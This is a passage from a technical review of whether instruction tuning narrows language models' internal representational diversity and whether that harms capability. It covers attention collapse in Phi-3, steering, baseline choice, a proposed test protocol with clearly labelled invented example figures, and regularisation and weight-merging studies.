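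Li and colleagues also trained each checkpoint on Alpaca Farm and had a language model compare the two tuned versions on a third set of instructions, AlpacaEval. The Anthropic-HH version won 14 per cent of comparisons when the checkpoint had less pretraining and 9 per cent when it had more. The researchers take this as a sign that models with more pretraining are more sensitive to the choice of SFT data. But the win rate could also have fallen just because the Alpaca Farm version improved while the Anthropic-HH version stayed as good as before.

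This result fits Li and colleagues' hypothesis that the extra directions serve memorisation. But pretraining also changes other things between the earlier and later checkpoints. The same paper cites earlier work on "catastrophic overtraining", in which very long pretraining makes a model's performance more easily damaged by changes to its parameters. That could explain the higher loss regardless of any change in rank.

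Effective rank fell during long stretches of pretraining in the same family of models. If long pretraining itself harms robustness, an experiment with checkpoints from one of those stretches would link poor performance on shifted data to lower rank, even if lower rank didn't cause it. A better test would compare models with equal amounts of pretraining and different ranks. It could also include RLVR, which lowered the effective rank of Tülu 3.1. If extra directions harm robustness, RLVR should improve a model's performance on shifted data.

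Sun and Troitskii found that cutting weak directions from an update reduced reliance on shortcuts. This also counts against premise 4, though the cuts may not have lowered the models' effective rank. Li and colleagues did not compare the tuned models with the same models before tuning. The evidence on data shift therefore weighs against premise 4 but does not refute it.

### Passive sentences in Phi-3

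Microsoft's Phi-3-mini shows the most extreme internal fragility. Noël compared the algebraic connectivity of its attention on active and passive sentences in ten languages. In English, connectivity was about 0.90 for active sentences. For passive sentences, it fell to 0.14 in layer 2 and 0.08 in layer 3, then mostly recovered by layer 6. Averaged over layers 2 to 5, the change from active to passive was −0.62 in English and no larger than 0.06 in the nine other languages. Phi-3.5-mini behaved almost identically in English. Questions with words such as "what" or "who" slightly raised Phi-3's connectivity, so not every departure from plain statements lowered it.

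How much connectivity falls depends on the sentences. In a later check on layer 2, ordinary English passives lowered it by 0.18, less than a quarter of the 0.76 in the main result. The drop was 0.13 with added adjectives and 0.24 with an added relative clause. Noël describes the sentence pairs as matched in meaning, but the printed example changes the verb and the person involved as well as the voice.

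Noël does not attribute the collapse to instruction tuning or to synthetic training data in general. The comparison with other Phi models suggested a more specific explanation.

| Model | English connectivity, active | Change in the passive |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Phi-2 | 0.20–0.30 | about 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.88 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | +0.01 |

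According to Noël, Microsoft trained the early models mainly on code and textbook-like text, then moved to multilingual chat with Phi-3. In this account, the network adapted by relying on a few attention heads in layer 2, which fail on English passives. Removing layer 2 reduced connectivity on active sentences to about 0.14 as well, which supports part of the account. The link to the curriculum is less certain because the models also differ in size and other ways. Noël calls for experiments that train identical networks on different curricula.

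The table also gives a reason to doubt that low connectivity is harmful in itself. Phi-1.5 and Phi-4 have low values even on ordinary English sentences, and Qwen2.5-7B's value is lower than Phi-3's layer 2 value on passives. Connectivity can also change for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Noël gave Phi-4 the same Japanese sentences in two scripts, connectivity was 0.78 in Japanese script and 0.25 in Latin letters.

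### A correlation that may rest on one language

Noël's main evidence that the collapse affects behaviour comes from Phi-3. Across languages, the change in connectivity has a correlation of −0.976 with the change in negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the model predicts a sentence. Passive sentences became harder to predict in languages where connectivity fell more. Noël concludes that connectivity accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in difficulty.

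However, English is an extreme outlier. In the published figures for ten languages, the difference between English and the average of the others makes up 99 per cent of the variation in connectivity change, so the variable does little more than distinguish English from the others. Even if connectivity change and difficulty were unrelated among the other nine languages, the correlation could still be −0.976 if English lay about 15 standard deviations from the rest in difficulty. For comparison, English lies more than 30 standard deviations from the rest in connectivity change.

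The coefficient first appeared in *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025), with the same confidence interval but for 20 languages. Both papers also give −0.143 for Llama, although the figure is for the 1-billion-parameter model in one and the 3-billion-parameter model in the other. Different data would be unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong. In the 20-language results, connectivity also fell in French, by 0.134, compared with 0.446 in English. English alone could not have made the correlation stronger than about −0.96, so French must have contributed if the 20-language description is correct.

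Outliers also affected another result in the 2025 paper. Noël compared the size of Phi-3's connectivity change in each language with that language's number of tokens per character. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was −0.44, but the rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, was +0.18.

The confidence interval for the behavioural correlation, −0.99 to −0.89, does not show whether the correlation depends on English. If Noël computed the interval by resampling languages, about a third of the samples would have left out English, so the correlation would have to be strong without it. But the standard formula, which assumes there are no extreme values, gives almost the same interval for ten languages, so Noël may have used that instead. Recomputing the correlation without English, and without French in the larger sample, would show whether it holds for the other languages.

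Even a sound correlation would not show that Phi-3 misunderstands passive sentences. A sentence can be harder to predict word by word and still be clear once the model has read it. Noël says that standard behavioural tests miss the collapse, so no one has yet shown that it causes practical harm.

### Repair by steering

An intervention gives better evidence than a correlation about whether connectivity matters. Noël averaged the layer-2 activations for 50 active sentences and for their passive counterparts, then subtracted the passive average from the active one. Adding a fraction of this difference to a passive sentence's activations, a method called steering, should make the network process the sentence more like an active one. The table shows how much of the lost connectivity returned and how perplexity changed, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

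| Model | Connectivity recovered | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 36.2% | 38.4 | 34.8 | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.4% | 113.0 | 90.9 | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3% | 131.0 | 95.9 | 26.8% |

Steering improved prediction most where it restored the least connectivity. Noël's explanation is that steering repairs a broken circuit in Phi-3 and strengthens healthy ones in the other two models. A simpler possibility is that it helps all three in the same way, by making passive sentences resemble the more common active ones, and that Phi-3's recovered connectivity is a side effect. Connectivity also did not track performance in another of Noël's tests, where prompting Phi-3 to reason step by step on a sample sentence gave excellent perplexity but the lowest connectivity of the conditions shown, about 0.02.

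Across a wider set of models, steering made base models 14.0 per cent worse on average and tuned models 1.5 per cent better. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, tuned models are more robust to steering, even though Noël reports that they have lower average connectivity.

Attention in Phi-3 can change abruptly in response to one construction in one language, but this provides little support for premise 4. The spectral entropy of the attention graph rose by about 0.45 on English passives, so its spectrum became more even as connectivity collapsed. Tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families processed the same kind of sentence without a collapse, so instruction tuning is not enough to cause one. Tuning might still have contributed in Phi-3, but Noël tested only the tuned versions of Phi-3 and Phi-3.5. Premise 4 remains largely untested for unusual constructions because no study has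 compared matched pairs on both their spectra and errors.

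## How to test the trade-off against the base model

To show that lost diversity causes the errors, researchers would have to change diversity directly and measure the effect on the scores. Measuring both spectra and errors in matched pairs, even in one study, would not be enough.

### What the trade-off predicts

Let $I$ be a model's score for following instructions, $D$ an index of its internal diversity, and $C$ a score for capability or robustness. The trade-off predicts that $D$ falls as tuning raises $I$. It also predicts that, among models with the same $I$, those with lower $D$ have lower $C$. For small changes,

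$$\Delta C = a\,\Delta I + b\,\Delta D + e .$$

Here $a$ is the effect of instruction following at fixed diversity, $b$ is the effect of diversity at fixed instruction following, and $e$ covers everything else that tuning changes, such as facts it overwrites. The trade-off exists only if $\Delta D$ is negative and $b$ is positive.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives one equation with three unknowns, $a$, $b$ and $e$. Suppose tuning raises instruction following by 50 points, lowers effective rank by 100 and lowers capability by 2 points. Lost diversity explains the whole capability loss if $b=0.02$ and the other two unknowns are zero, but none of it if $a=-0.04$ and the other two are zero.

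To estimate $b$, researchers need an intervention that changes diversity ($D$) while instruction following ($I$) stays the same. Comparing more pairs of base and tuned models would help only a little. $I$ and $D$ change by different amounts in different pairs, so a regression could in principle separate $a$ from $b$, but model families also differ in data, size and training method, and researchers could mistake any effect of those differences on $C$ for an effect of diversity. Blending base and tuned weights doesn't isolate $b$ either, because $I$ and $D$ both change as the tuned share grows.

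### When a base model is a fair baseline

Some base models have already had training in following instructions, because their developers put instruction data into pretraining. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Shengjie Xu, 2026) compares seven matched pairs that differ in whether pretraining included such data. According to Xu, Google kept instruction data out of Gemma 2's pretraining, while the Qwen team included it in Qwen2.5's.

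Xu tested how easily each model could be steered towards explaining things by analogy. The steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on prompts for an analogy and its average activations on prompts for a technical explanation. Xu added this vector to the activations while the model answered a neutral request. Another language model then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and instruction following, and Xu took the harmonic mean of the ratings.

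| Pair | Base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 |

By this test, the Qwen base models already behave much like their tuned versions. The steering vector was also nearly the same before and after tuning in Qwen (cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97) but not in Gemma (0.37 to 0.66). If instruction data lowers diversity, some of the loss in Qwen happened during pretraining, and comparing the base and tuned models would not reveal it.

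The scoring exaggerates the contrast. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for instruction following, which limits their harmonic mean to 2.43 even with perfect scores for analogy and fluency. Much of the Gemma gap therefore comes from these models not answering the question. Qwen2.5-14B's gap of 0.09 is also unreliable. On the larger test set, the tuned model scored 3.78 instead of 3.14. If the base model had still scored 3.05, the gap would have been 0.73, close to Llama's.

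Instruction data cannot explain the whole ranking either. Xu lists Llama 3.1, like Gemma, as pretrained with plain next-token prediction, yet Llama's gap is less than half of Gemma's smallest. Xu also measured how far steering shifted the output probabilities, but interpreted small shifts as a missing connection in Gemma's 9B base model and as an existing connection in the tuned Qwen2.5-32B.

Xu studied one direction in activation space, which may not behave like the whole spectrum. Guda's eight pairs allow a rough check. If instruction data in pretraining had already narrowed Qwen's activations, tuning should narrow them less in Qwen than in Gemma. The participation ratio of the outer region, F, fell by 15 and 34 per cent in the two Qwen pairs and by 11 and 45 per cent in the two Gemma pairs. There is no clear difference between the families, but two pairs from each are too few to settle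 the question. A safer baseline would be a pretraining checkpoint from before the developers added instruction data, where they have released one.

A fair comparison also needs a control for further training, because any extra training changes the weights. The tuned model should be compared with its base model after equal further training on ordinary text. Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder as a control, but it was trained on trillions of extra tokens, so the amount of training was not matched.

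Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched the number of tokens in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, but they compared specialised training with general SFT. Their control can show what safety training adds to SFT, but not how SFT differs from more pretraining. To compare SFT with more pretraining, researchers could match the number of tokens, the number of updates and the learning rate. RLVR has no fixed training text, so matching the number of updates and the size of the weight change would be more practical.

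### Prompts, templates and sample size

A chat template lays out a conversation for a tuned model, using special tokens to mark who is speaking. A base model may not have been trained on these tokens. When *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned base models in a similar layout, it had to copy the stored vectors for the special tokens from the tuned versions. A base model may therefore do badly with a chat template only because the input is unfamiliar.

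Giving each model its preferred format can itself change the result. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the distance between the tuned Qwen2.5 7B's answers and the target distribution was 0.540 in chat format and 0.459 in the base model's format. About a quarter of its gap from the base model therefore came from the format. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the two formats gave almost the same distance, 0.321 and 0.317. Testing both models in both formats would separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. For their main comparison of scores, Sorensen and colleagues tried three layouts with each tuned model and reported the best result, which makes it less likely that they underrated the tuned models.

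For internal measurements, both models should process identical text without special tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues used 12,000 prompts, balanced across general instructions, mathematics, code, safety, long reasoning and factual text. Each prompt had a fixed answer, which the models processed instead of generating their own. They analysed prompts, early parts of answers and late parts separately, because a model's activations might become less diverse only towards the end of an answer.

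The sample also has to be large. Suppose tuning halved the true participation ratio from 500 to 250. Under the approximate law of Chun and colleagues, the ratio measured on 1,000 independent texts, the number Zhao and colleagues used to compare whole texts, would fall by only 40 per cent. With 12,000 texts, it would fall by 49 per cent.

### The protocol step by step

1. Choose matched pairs whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 7B is available as a base model and after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Check what its pretraining data contained. Because related models are not independent evidence, include at least six families: with five, even complete agreement could not reach the 0.05 level in a two-sided sign test.
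2. Train the control on ordinary text, starting from the same base model.
3. Decide which indices should fall before measuring any of them. For weights, use the effective rank of each matrix and of the query–key and value–output products. For activations, use the centred effective rank and participation ratio at every layer. For attention, use the effective rank of the patterns and a count of what the heads do.
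4. Measure these indices at every stage, and in blends of base and tuned weights, to see whether diversity falls steadily as instruction following rises.
5. Score instruction following, capability and robustness separately. A capability test should not require the model to obey a format, so compare the probabilities of the possible answers after a few worked examples. For problems that need long solutions, use pass@k. Test rewording, shifted data and unusual constructions as three kinds of robustness.
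6. Raise and lower diversity while instruction following stays the same, then repeat the tests.

Step 3 matters because two spectral indices can move in opposite directions. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, show this for the matrix that describes how a layer mixes information between tokens. They divide its singular values by the largest, so that $\sigma_1=1$, and define the spectral gap as $\gamma=1-\sigma_2$. A large gap means that information spreads quickly between tokens. Their index of capacity, which they call effective rank but which is the stable rank, is

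$$1+(1-\gamma)^2+\sum_{i\ge3}\sigma_i^2 .$$

If the singular values are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the stable rank is 2.06 and the gap between the first two values is 0.1. If the second value falls to 0.5, the stable rank drops to 1.5 and the gap rises to 0.5. A researcher who chose the index after seeing the results could therefore report either a loss or a gain.

For step 6, researchers could add a penalty from Liu, Chen and colleagues to the tuning loss. It takes $m$ activation vectors, centres them, scales each to length 1, and averages the squared cosine between every two of the resulting vectors $u_i$:

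$$L=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(u_i\cdot u_j)^2 .$$

This is closely related to the participation ratio. Let $S=\frac1m\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$ and let $R$ be its participation ratio. The trace of $S$ is 1, so $R=1/\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$. The sum of squared cosines over all pairs, including each vector with itself, is $m^2\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2)=m^2/R$. Subtracting the $m$ self-pairs gives

$$L=\frac{m/R-1}{m-1}\approx\frac1R-\frac1m .$$

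Lowering the penalty therefore raises the participation ratio of the rescaled activations. Reversing the penalty's sign lowers the ratio, which gives the experiment the higher-ratio and lower-ratio conditions it needs.

The network could also lower the diversity penalty by adding variation that later layers don't use. To check for this, researchers could remove the added directions from the activations and see whether the model's answers change. They also need a control, such as a penalty on the length of activation vectors, because scaling every vector by the same factor doesn't change the diversity indices. If the control penalty improves capability as much as the diversity penalty does, the benefit comes from constraining training in general.

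Instruction following is hard to hold fixed because a strong penalty may slow learning. If every run stops at the same instruction-following score, some will have trained for longer than others. A better method is to save checkpoints throughout training, plot capability against instruction following for each penalty strength, and compare the curves at the same instruction-following score.

Blending the base and tuned models' weights takes less compute than using a penalty because it needs no training. If each group of layers is blended in its own proportion, different blends may follow instructions equally well but differ in diversity. Blending is a less precise test than a penalty because the blends also differ in other ways.

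### Two invented results

Every number in this table is invented. The first three rows are identical in both results, so you could not distinguish the results by comparing the base, control and tuned models.

| Invented model | Instruction following | Effective rank | Capability, result A | Capability, result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 400 | 62 | 62 |
| Ordinary-text control | 31 | 395 | 62 | 62 |
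| Tuned | 80 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuned with placebo penalty | 80 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuned, diversity lowered | 80 | 200 | 57 | 59.9 |
| Tuned, diversity raised | 80 | 390 | 63 | 60.2 |

Tuning lowers the effective rank by 95 relative to the control, so diversity does fall as instruction following rises. Result A also supports the other half of the claim, that lower diversity reduces capability. At the same level of instruction following, raising the rank from 200 to 390 adds 6 points of capability, so $b$ is about 0.032 points per unit of rank. A fall of 95 would therefore lower capability by about 3 points. The tuned model scores only 2 points below the control on capability, so the other effects of tuning must have added about 1 point. If each capability score has a standard error of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the loss from reduced rank runs from 2.3 to 3.7 points.

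In result B, the same change in rank adds only 0.3 points. The estimated loss from reduced diversity is about 0.15 points, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.8. Reduced diversity may still do some harm, but it can't explain most of the 2-point loss, so something else, such as forgotten facts, must be responsible for the rest.

If the tuned model's rank were 394, tuning would have had almost no effect on diversity beyond that of further training, and the trade-off claim would also fail for that index, whatever the value of $b$. The calculation has to be repeated for each robustness score, because lower diversity could make a model worse on shifted data but better on reworded prompts.

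### Penalties against representational collapse

In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues tested a penalty meant to prevent collapse, and in 2022 Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested others. Both groups fine-tuned models for narrow tasks, so they could not measure a trade-off between preventing collapse and following instructions in general.

Liu, Chen and colleagues extend this line of work to models that go through several stages of tuning. After each stage, they measured effective rank as a share of its maximum, then trained the model briefly on a new task to see how well it could still learn. They give these figures for one model family:

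| Checkpoint | Score on trained task | Effective rank | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

This result is the closest published match to the trade-off. Effective rank and the ability to learn a new task fell together, with a correlation of 0.99 over the five checkpoints. But the new-task score correlates almost as strongly with the number of completed stages (−0.985), so anything that builds up with training could have caused the decline. General SFT, the stage most like ordinary instruction tuning, accounts for only 1.6 of the 10.3 points lost.

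Liu, Chen and colleagues recognise that such correlations are weak evidence of cause and that interventions would give stronger evidence. They plot the trade-off between performance on the trained task and the health of the activations for their penalty and other remedies. But the main text gives no scores for the penalty, and it describes what many of the other checks would show instead of what they showed. The penalty's effect on capability at a fixed level of instruction following is therefore still unknown.

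Tao and colleagues changed the network instead of the loss, adding a path beside each attention module that passes on a weighted average of recent tokens. The averaging window doubles in width with each layer. On NoLiMa, a test of finding information in long texts, the modified model kept 83 per cent accuracy at eight times its training length, about 30 and 50 points more than two rival designs. They meant the path to improve the attention spectrum, but it also gives information a new route between distant tokens, which could explain the gain by itself. When the path's strength was fixed, accuracy on MMLU was 21 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment did not compare base and tuned models.

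### Spectrum Tuning

In Spectrum Tuning, "spectrum" means the range of a model's possible outputs, not singular values. Sorensen and colleagues wanted models that could follow a new pattern from examples, such as one person's opinions or draws from an unknown distribution. Ordinary instruction tuning often made this harder. Accuracy on these tasks fell significantly from the base model to the tuned model in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose significantly in 7. On general capability tests, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

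Their alternative starts from the base model and trains it for one pass over data from more than 40 sources. Each training text contains a task description and many valid outputs in random order. Only the outputs count toward the loss. Because the next output is unpredictable, the model minimizes the loss by spreading its probability over all the valid outputs, then adjusting as it processes more examples.

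On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models predicted answers better than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other, though accuracy mostly stayed level. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to damage the ability to follow a new pattern, and the choice of data and format matters.

Sorensen and colleagues trained on distributions instead of conversations, so their models may not carry out ordinary requests as well as the standard tuned versions. Their comparison does not control for instruction following, and it covers only outputs, not activations. Measuring effective rank in the base, standard and spectrum-tuned versions on the same texts would show whether the recovered ability comes with recovered internal diversity.

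### Entropy penalties in pretraining

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) tried to make a model's output probabilities more even during pretraining. The loss was the usual next-token loss minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the predictions, so a larger $\lambda$ rewarded evenness more. Mahapatra trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at four values of $\lambda$, then compared how often the models used 24 features of style, such as semicolons and bullet points, with how often they appear in the training text. The comparison is expressed as a ratio, where 1 means equal use.

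| $\lambda$ | Average style ratio | Perplexity | Share of distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

In the table, the weakest penalty brought the style ratio closest to 1 and barely raised perplexity, which contradicts Mahapatra's conclusion that only a strong penalty helps. The middle strength made the ratio worse. The average can also mislead, since one feature at twice its normal rate and another at zero would average exactly 1.

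At the penalty's highest strength, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely tokens, compared with 48 without the penalty. Mahapatra argues that this reflects greater diversity and not lower quality. But random words would also produce many distinct sequences, so high variety does not show that the text is good. The model had no instruction tuning, and Mahapatra leaves studying its activations to future work. Flatter logits alone can raise output entropy, so the result does not show whether the model's internal computation became more diverse.

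### Merging base and tuned weights

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended the weights of base and tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, calibration error was 0.02 to 0.07 in the Gemma and Qwen base models and 0.33 to 0.66 in the tuned ones.

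Some blends were more accurate than both the base and tuned models and recovered much of the calibration lost in tuning. For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, the best blend was over 4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the tuned model. Tuning had lowered accuracy in both, so the gains over the base models were smaller, at least 1.4 and 2.4 points respectively. Choosing the best blend for each benchmark overstates the benefit, but Hu and colleagues found that blending the two models equally also worked well across benchmarks. In Gemma 3 12B, blending made the answers more varied while keeping them useful.

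The results fit a trade-off in which moving back towards the base model restores diversity and, with it, capability. But instruction following was not held constant, because it declined as the base model's share grew, and Hu and colleagues did not report any measure of internal diversity. Measuring it in their blends would take little compute because the blends need no training.

They also found that applying more than 100% of the changes from tuning damaged performance catastrophically. The most extreme blend tested by Jang and colleagues applied 125%, so its narrower answers may partly reflect damage to the network.

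Averaging weights can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to diversity. To test for this, one could blend the tuned model with ordinary-text controls of different effective ranks, as well as with the base model. If accuracy rises by the same amount regardless of the control's rank, restored diversity is not the reason.
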